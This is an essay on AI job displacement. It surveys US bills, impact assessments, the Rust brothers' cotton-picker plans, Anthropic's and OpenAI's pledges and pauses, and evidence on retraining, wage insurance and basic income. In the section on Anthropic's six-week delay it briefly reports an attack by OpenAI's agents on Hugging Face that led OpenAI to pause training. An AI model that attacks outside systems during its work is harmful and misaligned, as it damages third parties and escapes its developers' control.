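| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Indicators | Sent to a Senate committee in November 2025; House version in June 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Indicators | Senate hearing in July 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Indicators | Discussion draft |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act | Estimates and indicators, with public money for workers | Text published in July 2026 |
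| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Public money for workers | Announced in September 2026 |

None of these proposals had become law when Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) was updated in August. The only enacted law it listed was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images posted without consent. In December, Giella still described the Warner–Hawley measure as a bill. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

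Thresholds that trigger action automatically appear mainly in a proposal from OpenAI, an AI developer. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI passes defined levels. The Decoder reports that this help would end once conditions settled. OpenAI also wants workers to have a formal say in how employers use AI, but its plan would not require employers to delay using it.

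### Impact assessments and consultation

Some laws already require organisations to assess AI before using it, but those assessments cover other harms. Under the EU AI Act, public bodies must assess how high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights, as must firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027. Colorado's 2024 AI law required firms to assess high-risk systems for discrimination, but legislators delayed it before it took effect.

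These assessments would cover whether the insurer's software set unfair premiums, but not whether its AI agent would put 300 people out of work. They also leave much of the judgement to the organisation under scrutiny. The Knight essay points out that the EU law mostly lets developers and deployers carry out their assessments without outsiders. Legislators could add an employment section to the existing forms, which would be simpler than creating a new procedure, but someone independent would still have to read it.

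Consultation with workers has gone further than assessment. In Las Vegas, hotel and casino workers won contracts in 2023 that give them advance notice of new technology and severance pay if it eliminates their jobs. The American dockworkers' 2025 contract has stronger limits on automation. Such agreements cover only workplaces with unions strong enough to win them, which excludes most call centres.

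German law comes nearest to the fourth stage. An employer must tell its works council, which the staff elect, about plans to use AI. If it closes a site, for whatever reason, it must negotiate a "social plan" to soften the losses to staff, and if the talks fail, an arbitration board can impose one. The board can make the employer pay, but it can't make it delay the closure or keep the site open.

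### Where the design could fail

Forecasts of job losses are unreliable. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon outperform them, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists. Forecasts for the next few years also differ widely. Hawley says experts project that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while most witnesses at the July 2026 Senate hearing expected AI to change people's tasks rather than cause mass unemployment.

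The four stages rely less on forecasts than a single decision made in advance would. In the insurer's case, the forecast was wrong, and the June figures corrected it before the second round of cuts. The West Coast dockers' experience shows what can go wrong without such a trigger. Their union gave up its pay guarantee in 1966, the year their hours peaked. But waiting for results means some people suffer before anyone acts. At the insurer, the first 150 staff had already lost their jobs when the indicators passed their trigger levels.

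Causes are also hard to establish. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions the assumption, made in most of the reporting bills, that layoffs can be reliably attributed to AI. The unsettled dispute over young workers' hiring is a reason to share that doubt.

Public support shouldn't depend on proof that AI caused a job loss. Under Warner's fund bill, workers wouldn't have to show that AI was the main cause. Some money would go to people who lost their jobs for other reasons, but they need help too. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that an earlier federal programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, failed many workers because its eligibility rules were too restrictive. Cause matters more when one firm has to pay, but even then officials don't need to explain the whole labour market, because the insurer's own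 plan shows one software contract replacing 300 salaries.

If a duty applies only to layoffs attributed to AI, firms can avoid it by giving another reason. American employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of the total, according to figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas reported by Giella. New York's official count of such cuts was zero in its first year. Most of the national cuts may have been in other states or in layoffs too small to need a notice, but executives also have more reason to mention AI to investors than to a labour department. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that a checkbox would be only a formality without clear guidance.

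The best reply is to make the duty depend on the size of the cut, as the German rules do. If the insurer owes £675,000 only when AI is the cause, it has an incentive to call the closure a restructuring. Making it owe the money whatever the cause removes that incentive. Payroll records would also be harder to manipulate than a form. At the Senate hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank suggested adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file, and Warner's bill would pay states to collect job titles, hours and locations. Officials could then see customer-service jobs disappearing whatever explanation employers gave, including when firms stopped replacing people who left.

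Established companies could use the process to obstruct rivals. Drug makers have petitioned the FDA to delay cheaper copies of their products, and opponents of building projects have sued over environmental studies to delay construction. A large insurer could similarly keep challenging a smaller competitor's estimate until the competitor ran out of money.

Legislators could limit this by exempting small firms, letting deployments go ahead after a short deadline, and allowing only affected workers and local authorities to object. The body in the insurer's case can delay cuts for a fixed time but can't forbid them, so rivals have less to gain. German law exempts companies in their first four years from an imposed social plan. But exemptions create a different problem, because a new insurer that uses AI from the start has no staff to dismiss and files no estimate, while the older company that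 loses customers to it has to report every layoff. Only indicators for the whole occupation would show the newcomer's effect on jobs, and public money would have to cover the losses.

The oversight body might also not last. Warner's fund could spend only what Congress approved in its regular spending bills, so a future Congress could leave the money unspent without abolishing anything. If the body could spend a dedicated levy without a yearly vote, it would be harder to defund than the OTA was, although legislators could still repeal the levy.

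## Can a developer protect the people its product displaces?

Some inventors have tried to protect displaced workers without waiting for a regulator. John and Mack Rust, who lost the race to sell a mechanical cotton picker, spent much of the 1930s looking for a way to sell theirs without ruining the people who picked by hand, but none of their plans worked. AI developers, who have far more money, now make some similar promises.

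### Four plans for a cotton picker

The Rusts expected their machine to put huge numbers of people out of work, and so did many Southerners. Matthews describes a panic after a 1935 magazine article praised the picker's speed. One Mississippi newspaper called for the machine to be sunk in the river, and the political boss of Memphis urged Tennessee to ban such machines.

John Rust was a socialist, and the brothers first offered control of the picker's marketing to the Southern Tenant Farmers Union, which represented the sharecroppers they expected the machine to harm. The union might then have decided which planters got a machine and on what terms, but it was too poor to accept.

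They also wanted state and federal governments to introduce the picker and spend some of the profits on social insurance and new rural industries. John Rust hoped the League of Nations' labour office would control the machine's use abroad. Mack showed a machine to First Lady Eleanor Roosevelt in 1939. No American government adopted the idea, and federal farm payments were meanwhile encouraging planters to dismiss their tenants.

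Another plan was to lease the picker instead of selling it. A planter would have to pay a minimum wage, limit working hours, employ no children and let workers bargain collectively. If the planter broke these terms, the brothers would take the machine back, which they could not do after a sale. But the journalist Robert Straus pointed out in 1936 that the terms would make planters want a picker that came without them, and that a rival could supply one. The Rusts came to agree. Science News' *Rust Brothers Change Original Plan to Lease Cotton-Pickers* (1937) dates their change of plan to that December or shortly before.

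Their last plan was the Rust Foundation, which opened in 1938. It was supposed to own all the patents and all the company's shares, and to spend the profits on retraining and relief for displaced sharecroppers. Nobody in the foundation or the company, including the brothers, could earn more than ten times the pay of the lowest-paid employee.

The foundation plan did not have the lease's problem, because planters would have bought the picker on ordinary terms and a rival could not have won them over by offering fewer conditions. But the plan depended on the company making a profit. The company never made one, and the foundation never owned the invention. John Rust had already said in 1936 that the foundation's help would be "mere drops in the bucket".

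### Must a firm win before it can help?

In 1939 the brothers planned to build six pickers, but none was ready in time for the harvest. One did some picking late in the season and revealed serious faults. The brothers ran out of money before they could fix the faults, and their company went bankrupt.

John Rust later redesigned the machine, and two other manufacturers produced it. He estimated that they had made about 3,500 by 1953, when International Harvester had sold 8,857. Rust eventually became wealthy, according to UALR Public Radio, and used some of the money to pay his debts and endow college scholarships, but the displaced pickers got no retraining fund.

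Matthews argues from this that any company has to win before it can help anyone, because a company that fails has no profits to share and no customers to set terms for. But high standards cost money and make winning harder, so the company will probably have to give up the standards that were its reason for wanting to win. Matthews concludes that for-profit firms can do little good that would not have happened without them.

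He compares John Rust with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who also hoped to do good by founding a company. Anthropic has defended looser limits on risk by arguing that it would stop being competitive if it alone accepted limits that were too strict.

The Rusts' story supports only half of this argument. It shows that a bankrupt firm can't help the people it displaces, but not that high standards caused the bankruptcy. The brothers dropped the lease conditions before trying to build pickers for sale in any number, and then failed because the machine was not durable enough and they ran out of money. Hand picking was also still so cheap in Mississippi in 1939 that even a company with no social aims would have struggled to sell pickers there.

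### When could a developer's conditions hold?

Straus's objection to the lease depends on how soon a rival arrives. Suppose the developer of the AI agent used by the invented insurer requires every buyer to pay dismissed staff half their wages for six months. For 300 people on £30,000 a year, this would cost £2.25 million. The agent saves the insurer £7 million a year, or about £580,000 a month.

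If an equally good agent without the condition will go on sale in two months, waiting for it will cost the insurer about £1.2 million, so the insurer should wait. If that agent is six months away, waiting will cost £3.5 million, and the insurer does better to accept the condition. The developer needs a lead of about four months for accepting to be the insurer's better choice.

That is close to the leads AI companies have. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The best developer might therefore be able to insist on one modest payment. It could hardly require the insurer to keep half the staff, because that would cost £4.5 million every year and the insurer could switch suppliers as soon as a rival caught up. Even a long lead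 in the most advanced models would give the developer little power over call centres if older, cheaper models could already do the work.

The Rusts might have had much longer. International Harvester did not mass-produce its picker until the late 1940s, more than a decade after the Rusts gave up their lease plan. In the meantime, they competed mainly with hand pickers, whose employers didn't have to accept any of the Rusts' conditions.

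Patents can extend a lead, but they protect a particular design rather than the work it does. The brothers eventually owned 47 patents, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, but International Harvester still built a successful picker with barbed spindles. AI developers have the same problem, since competitors can train their own models to do the same job.

Law works better because it can apply the same conditions to every supplier, or directly to every employer. A legislature could have imposed nearly all the terms of the Rusts' lease on planters, whoever built their machines. But when Congress set a national minimum wage in 1938, it left out farm workers. A national law also can't stop an employer from moving work abroad, although insurance claims work is easier to move than cotton farming.

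*Agreement among rivals* could have a similar effect, but each company would gain by breaking it, and competition law limits what rivals may agree. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. That summer, more than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Companies can therefore ask for a rule that none of them would follow alone, and they could ask for one on severance pay.

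Amodei also believes that good practices can spread without a rule, through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy also encourages rivals to build powerful AI faster, and that the standards they copy may still be far too low.

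The strategy seems particularly weak when the harm is displacement. Better security protects the customer as well as the public, so customers may pay for it. But a condition that protects call-centre staff makes the agent less valuable to the insurer, because much of the insurer's saving comes from no longer paying them. A developer that tried to help might still attract recruits, but its customers would have a financial reason to choose a competitor without such conditions.

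### What AI developers have committed to

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance their shareholders' interests with the public good. This form lets directors accept lower profits for a public purpose, but doesn't require them to help any particular group. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when that benefit becomes costly.

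OpenAI and Anthropic also each have a body meant to protect the company's mission. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company's founders and employees can together overrule it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's share filing. Such bodies could defend a decision to help displaced workers only after someone had made it.

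Both companies also publish economic proposals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei calls lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and wants governments to measure it better. He proposes insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and training grants. If AI permanently reduces demand for labour, he expects many people to need long-term income support, which could be funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Governments would have to carry out nearly all of these proposals.

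Anthropic tracks how people use Claude in its Economic Index, which has helped researchers study the decline in young people's employment. Amodei says the company encourages customers to do more with their existing staff instead of only cutting costs. This advice is the closest Anthropic comes to the Rusts' lease conditions, but customers who ignore it can still use the product.

The pledges of money are more substantial. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, which will receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If Anthropic were worth $100 billion at the baseline, the fund's 5% would be worth $5 billion. If the company's value then rose to $150 billion and the board added the 2%, the fund's 7% would be worth $10.5 billion.

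Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists labour-market disruption as one problem the company's fund might address, possibly by paying people directly. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem. The Rust Foundation was supposed to own the Rusts' company. Anthropic will instead wholly own its fund, and displaced workers will have no right to any of the money.

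OpenAI's main idea is a national fund that would invest in AI companies and could pay the returns to citizens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company offered to donate 1% to 5% of its shares. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*, other AI companies would give similar stakes, but the talks were preliminary in July and any deal would probably need approval from Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a compulsory version, with a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock.

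| Commitment | What it binds the company to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status (both companies) | Balancing profit with a public purpose | How to measure the benefit, and who receives it |
| Economic Index (Anthropic) | Nothing lasting, since publication is voluntary | Whether it continues |
| Policy proposals (both companies) | Nothing | Whether any government adopts them |
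| $200 million for labour-market effects (Anthropic) | A fixed amount of spending | How much reaches displaced workers |
| Public Benefit Fund (Anthropic) | 5% of shares, if stockholders approve | Further shares, and how to spend the money |
| Stake in a national wealth fund (OpenAI) | Nothing yet | The size of the stake, rivals' contributions and Congress's approval |

These sums would be small if AI displaced many workers. If it eliminated five million jobs, $200 million would be $40 per displaced worker. The fund's first 5% would add a one-time $1,000 per worker for every $100 billion that Anthropic was worth. Anthropic would not be responsible for all of those job losses, and it has other causes to support.

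Sharing profits still has an advantage over setting conditions, because it doesn't make the product less attractive to buyers. The fund would also grow if Anthropic made large profits from automation. But if a rival sold most of the AI that replaced people, those people could lose just as much while Anthropic's fund had little money to distribute. A national fund with shares in every major developer would be much less exposed to that risk.

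### Anthropic's six-week delay

A developer can also slow down. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to run a copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

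In September, Amodei had listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but his two reasons for slowing down were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, not displacement. Better security and alignment would not stop an employer from using the finished model to replace staff, and a more trustworthy model might be easier to use that way. Amodei did add that more time would help the public decide how to use the technology.

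Anthropic's other pauses have similar aims. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI. OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face breach, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), so that pause was a response to a malfunction.

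Any of these pauses could delay some job losses as a side effect, especially if employers have to wait for a model that can do a new kind of work. But six weeks is less than the 60 days' notice that American law requires before many mass layoffs, and employers can keep using the models already on sale. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with a six-week pause would still bring far more progress than a full year did before.

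The delay weakens the strongest version of Matthews's argument. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, but a month later the company accepted a delay on its own. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, so it could afford a sacrifice that would have ruined the Rusts. Still, a leading firm evidently has some room to act alone.

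Anthropic has not used that freedom to protect displaced workers, and the laws it proposes would not require other developers to do so. Amodei's June plan would let the government block a model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. For job losses, he proposed incentives and income support, but the government could not block a model on the grounds that it would put too many people out of work.

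## What has helped people displaced by a technology that works?

Governments have tried for decades to help people who lose their jobs to changes that benefit most of the country. The best-studied attempt is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. A machinist laid off because of imports and a claims handler laid off because of AI both need an income and a new job.

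### Two verdicts on retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which dates from 1962, combined extra months of unemployment benefits with free training. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarises the official evaluation of the programme as it worked in the mid-2000s. Researchers matched people who used TAA with unemployed people who weren't eligible but had similar ages, schooling, earnings and local job markets. They followed most of both groups for about four years.

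The results were disappointing. About 66% of TAA participants got some training, compared with 27% of the comparison group, and participants earned much less for the first two years because so many were studying. In the fourth year, they earned either $3,300 less than the comparison group or about the same, depending on how the researchers chose that group. Only 37% of the participants who had trained for an occupation and had a job by then were working in that occupation. Leibenluft (2026) quotes the evaluation's estimate that TAA cost society $53,802 more per participant than it returned, in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*.

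Hyman (2018) used a different method in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* and reached a more favourable result. Government investigators decided whether imports had caused each layoff, and some approved far more applications than others, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different decisions depending on who handled their case. Hyman used these differences to estimate TAA's effect on about 300,000 workers. People who retrained gave up about $10,000 in pay while they studied, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages.

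There are several reasons why the two studies disagree:

- Four years is long enough to capture the whole cost of a two-year course but only some of its benefits.
- About half of the trainees in the official evaluation finished after the recession of 2007–2009 had begun, while more of the comparison group had found work before it.
- About half of the participants took the income support without TAA-funded training, and their results were especially poor. Some of them expected to retire.
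- Matching allows only for differences that researchers can see. If people with worse prospects were more likely to enrol, TAA would look less effective than it was.

Hyman's study is the stronger evidence that retraining can raise earnings, because its method deals better with the last problem. But it mainly measures the effect on borderline cases, where a strict investigator and a lenient one might disagree.

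Even on Hyman's figures, retraining cost roughly as much as the trainee gained. TAA spent about $10,000 a year on each trainee's course and $15,000 on extended benefits, or $50,000 over two years, although the benefits also supported people who had no wage. Hyman puts the annual rate of return between zero and 9.1%. By the tenth year, the yearly gain had disappeared in states where courses were short, but not elsewhere. Hyman suspects that short courses taught skills that soon became obsolete, which could happen faster with AI.

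### Topping up pay in a worse job

*Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* points out that ordinary unemployment benefits don't make up for lower pay in a displaced worker's next job. Wage insurance covers part of that loss. TAA offered it to people aged 50 and over, paying up to half of the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. On those terms, someone who earned £30,000 at the invented insurer's call centre and took a job at £22,000 could get up to £4,000 a year.

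*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the paper subtracted the change at 50 among workers whose applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance the government had rejected.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four. Over those four years, workers who were slightly too young to qualify earned about $68,600 in total. Eligible workers earned more than $18,000 on top of that, or about a quarter more, not counting the wage insurance payments.

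Eligible workers earned more mainly because they went back to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that subsidizing low pay led them to take bad jobs. The government also gained money overall, because it collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

This is the best result of any instrument here, but it comes from people aged about 50 in a small programme. If thousands of claims handlers were competing for the same vacancies, helping one get hired sooner might leave another waiting. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimate leaves out such effects.

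The details of the rules also seem to matter. A Canadian trial with a more generous subsidy had modest effects, partly because people had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found jobs took longer than that. In Germany, where workers had to apply before starting the new job, few people took part. Wage insurance also pays nothing to someone who can't find a job.

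### Notice before a layoff

Notice is cheaper for the government than retraining. Someone who learns in January that their job will end in June can look for another while still earning. The National Academies found that workers with notice spent less time unemployed, but this is not conclusive, because most American employers in the 1980s could choose whether to give notice, and those that gave it may have employed people with better prospects. A more convincing test would compare similar workers who got different amounts of notice because of a legal threshold.

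Advance notice of layoffs could also make retraining work better. TAA participation did not peak until the third quarter after people lost their jobs. D'Amico and Schochet found that those who started training sooner did better afterwards, though this may be because they were more motivated. With six months' notice, a worker could choose a course before their wages stopped.

### Why people stay in towns that lose their work

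Notice and retraining are less useful where the main employer has closed and nobody else is hiring. Trade Adjustment Assistance gave such places so little help that, according to Leibenluft, researchers can hardly evaluate that help. A 1993 programme for counties that lost jobs to the North American Free Trade Agreement received less than $45 million and took more than three years to start paying out. A larger programme for communities began in 2009, but Congress had repealed it by 2012.

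Moving to a better job market costs money just when a family has lost its income. A house in a declining town sells for little, a partner may still have a job there, and grandparents nearby may look after the children. Some people also stay because they expect the old industry to recover.

Hyman's study suggests that, in areas with high unemployment, training made displaced workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local job market and 28 points more likely to change industry. That is good for those workers, but the towns they leave lose customers and taxpayers. Wage insurance did not make people more likely to move, so it may suit a government that wants to support a town as well as its residents.

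### People whom the schemes miss

Trade Adjustment Assistance's worst failure was that it reached so few people. The government approved none of the 26 applications it received in the programme's first six years. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports cost as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Service workers, such as call-centre staff, could not qualify until 2009. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it now serves only people approved before then.

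Applicants for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. The Century Foundation has proposed extending TAA to technology, using a government list of affected occupations to help decide who qualifies. With a list, workers would have to prove much less about why they lost their jobs, but officials would have to update it quickly as AI improved.

Casual workers often fall outside such schemes, as the Class B dockers did in 1960. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that many freelancers and gig workers do not pay into social insurance and cannot expect benefits from it. A freelance translator who stops getting commissions, for example, has no employer to give notice and no layoff to report.

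A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would extend unemployment insurance to more kinds of workers. It would also raise the usual maximum duration of benefits from 26 weeks to 52 once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The extra weeks would help in a deep recession, but workers displaced by AI might not get them if job losses were confined to a few occupations and overall unemployment stayed low.

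Young people who never get a first job are harder to help. Wage insurance is based on the difference between a worker's old and new wages, and TAA required a layoff, so neither would cover those the hypothetical insurer no longer hires.

One solution is to calculate payments from a fixed benchmark instead of the old wage. Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project paid people half of the gap between their earnings and a set amount if they found full-time work within a year. Hyman and colleagues note that it raised employment and earnings and paid for itself. It served lone parents on welfare, so it is only indirect evidence about school-leavers. A similar scheme for young people would also subsidise many who would never have worked in a call centre.

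Topping up pay would not replace what people learn in a first job. A claims handler who starts at 21 may be managing a team at 30. Governments could pay firms to take on trainees, but if AI does the simple tasks, firms would need other work for beginners to practise on.

### Shares, dividends and basic income

Payments to everyone would avoid these gaps, since nobody would have to prove they had lost a job. The largest American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to put half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts, and that if a company also had other lines of business, the public would own a share of only the AI part. Sanders values the fund at about $7 trillion and wants it to pay everyone $1,000 a year. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies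 abroad.

OpenAI proposed both a national fund and taxes on automated work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The industry-funded scheme in Senator Mark Kelly's bill would instead pay for job training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net, according to supporters quoted by his office.

Alaska provides the closest evidence on dividends. Since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly share of a fund built on oil revenue, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time.

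The best American evidence on basic income is a trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund. OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less on average than the comparison group. The trial shows that most people keep working when they get a temporary payment, but not how people would live on a permanent one if there were few jobs to return to.

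The table uses round assumptions: 340 million residents, 265 million adults, and a 5% annual return on any fund.

| Scheme | Who pays | What it would pay | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Large AI companies, in stock | About $1,000 a year per resident | Alaska's dividend |
| A fund with 5% of the same companies' stock | The companies, in stock | About $100 a year per resident | Alaska's dividend |
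| A 5% tax on $500 billion of AI spending | Users or suppliers of AI | $5,000 a year for each of five million displaced workers | Economic models only |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | Taxpayers in general | $12,000 a year per adult, or $3.2 trillion in total | OpenResearch's trial |

A 5% return on the $7 trillion in Sanders's fund would be $350 billion a year, and 340 million payments of $1,000 would cost $340 billion. That would leave only $10 billion for the health care, education and housing that the fund is also meant to support, according to *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026). The 5% is also uncertain, because companies that reinvest their profits pay small dividends and the fund might have to sell shares. If share prices halved, a payment set at 5% of the fund's value would also halve.

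If the fund paid only the five million office workers in the earlier example, who earned $50,000 each, it could replace all of their lost wages and still have $100 billion a year left. Divided among everyone, the same money would replace 2% of each displaced worker's old pay. A universal dividend shares AI's profits widely, but targeted help can compensate the people who lose most at a much lower cost, provided that it reaches them, and help from TAA usually did not.

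### What money does not replace

Losing a job can also mean losing a place in the community, and Leibenluft cites research suggesting that people suffer in a distinct way when they lose something they once had. American unions called TAA "burial insurance" because they wanted to keep the jobs. Democracy Journal similarly argues that AI policy should aim for "universal economic dignity" instead of a universal basic income.

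The trials provide little evidence about status, because most participants had not recently lost a career. In OpenResearch's trial, recipients felt less stress in the first year, but the improvement soon faded. They did not get noticeably better jobs than the comparison group. This is evidence that a basic income, at least at $1,000 a month for three years, does not give workers much more bargaining power by letting them hold out for a better offer.

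Evidence from TAA suggests that compensation reduces people's anger at the change that cost them their jobs. Leibenluft describes research by Margalit, which found that voters in the 2004 election punished the president's party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the government had turned down more of the workers who applied for TAA. Kim and Pelc found that counties with more successful applications were less likely to ask for tariffs. But reducing people's anger doesn't give them influence, and it might even weaken the pressure on politicians to do more. No trial has tested whether a whole population living on public payments would keep its political weight.

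Some proposals try to share power as well as money. Sanders's fund would hold half of the voting shares in AI companies, which Tom's Hardware says would let it block decisions that hurt the public. According to Fortune (2026), the president would nominate the fund's seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. Displaced workers would therefore influence the fund only through elections.

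*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) suggests letting unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that people who lose their jobs have a reason to join. Unions already help run unemployment insurance in Belgium, Denmark and Sweden, where membership is far higher than in the United States, though those countries also differ from the United States in many other ways. Such unions could press governments for better benefits, but their power over employers would still depend on having enough members whose work employers needed.
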